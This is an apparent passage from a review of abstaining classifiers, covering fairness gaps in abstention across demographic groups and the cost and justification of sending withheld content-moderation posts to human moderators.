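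A different measure of confidence reduced that gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second set of photos, this measure raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points and didn't reliably narrow the gap. For one model, it was no better than adding random noise to the confidence scores, which also evens out coverage while lowering accuracy.

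Jones and colleagues had more success when they first trained the model to reduce its loss on whichever group it performed worst on, then added a threshold for abstaining. The training made accuracy more equal across groups, and abstaining then improved it for every group. This training requires knowing each training item's group, and Jones and colleagues did not study whether the model answered equally often for each group.

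Other methods change the abstention rule. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) presents a method that also withholds predictions that look discriminatory, and reports smaller differences in error rates between demographic groups on data about reoffending. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that researchers typically check fairness only for broad groups, which can hide differences within them.

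A model that abstains more often for some groups is not always unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how pupils will do on maths questions. The models abstained on 19–22% of predictions for each gender, but on 22–29% for older pupils and 15–18% for younger ones. The researchers think this is probably because older pupils get harder questions. A developer can test this kind of explanation by comparing groups' abstention rates on items of similar difficulty or, for disputed labels, on items with similar vote shares.

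Abstention also lets a developer deliberately treat people unequally. Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while keeping its accuracy high, and proposes audits that check whether the reported uncertainty is genuine.

Most of this evidence comes from images or from tasks with an accepted correct answer, and the models abstained because their confidence was low, not because annotators had disagreed. The toxic comments in Jones and colleagues' study are the closest match to disputed items. A developer who trains a model to abstain on disputed items should therefore measure coverage and accuracy separately for each group and topic.

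### What happens to the post

In content moderation, if a model abstains and nothing further happens, the post stays up, as if it had been labelled "harmless". The platform can instead send the post to a moderator, which is expensive. In Khurana and colleagues' experiment, the best method reached 95% accuracy on hate speech only by abstaining on about half of the posts. A real platform would probably need to send a smaller share to moderators, since most ordinary posts are easier to judge than those in a hate speech dataset, but even 5% of a million posts a day would leave moderators with 50,000 to review.

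Khurana and colleagues also point out that methods of this kind assume that whoever takes over will be more accurate than the model. This assumption is reasonable if the moderator can see the rest of the conversation or knows the dialect, but it fails when people disagree about values. Suppose the post is one of the jokes that 60% of people find toxic. If the model removes it, 60% agree with the outcome. If a randomly chosen moderator decides, an average of only 52% agree, because the moderator sometimes belongs to the minority. A panel of five moderators raises the figure to 54%. Human review of such posts therefore needs a different justification, such as giving the person who posted the joke someone to appeal to.
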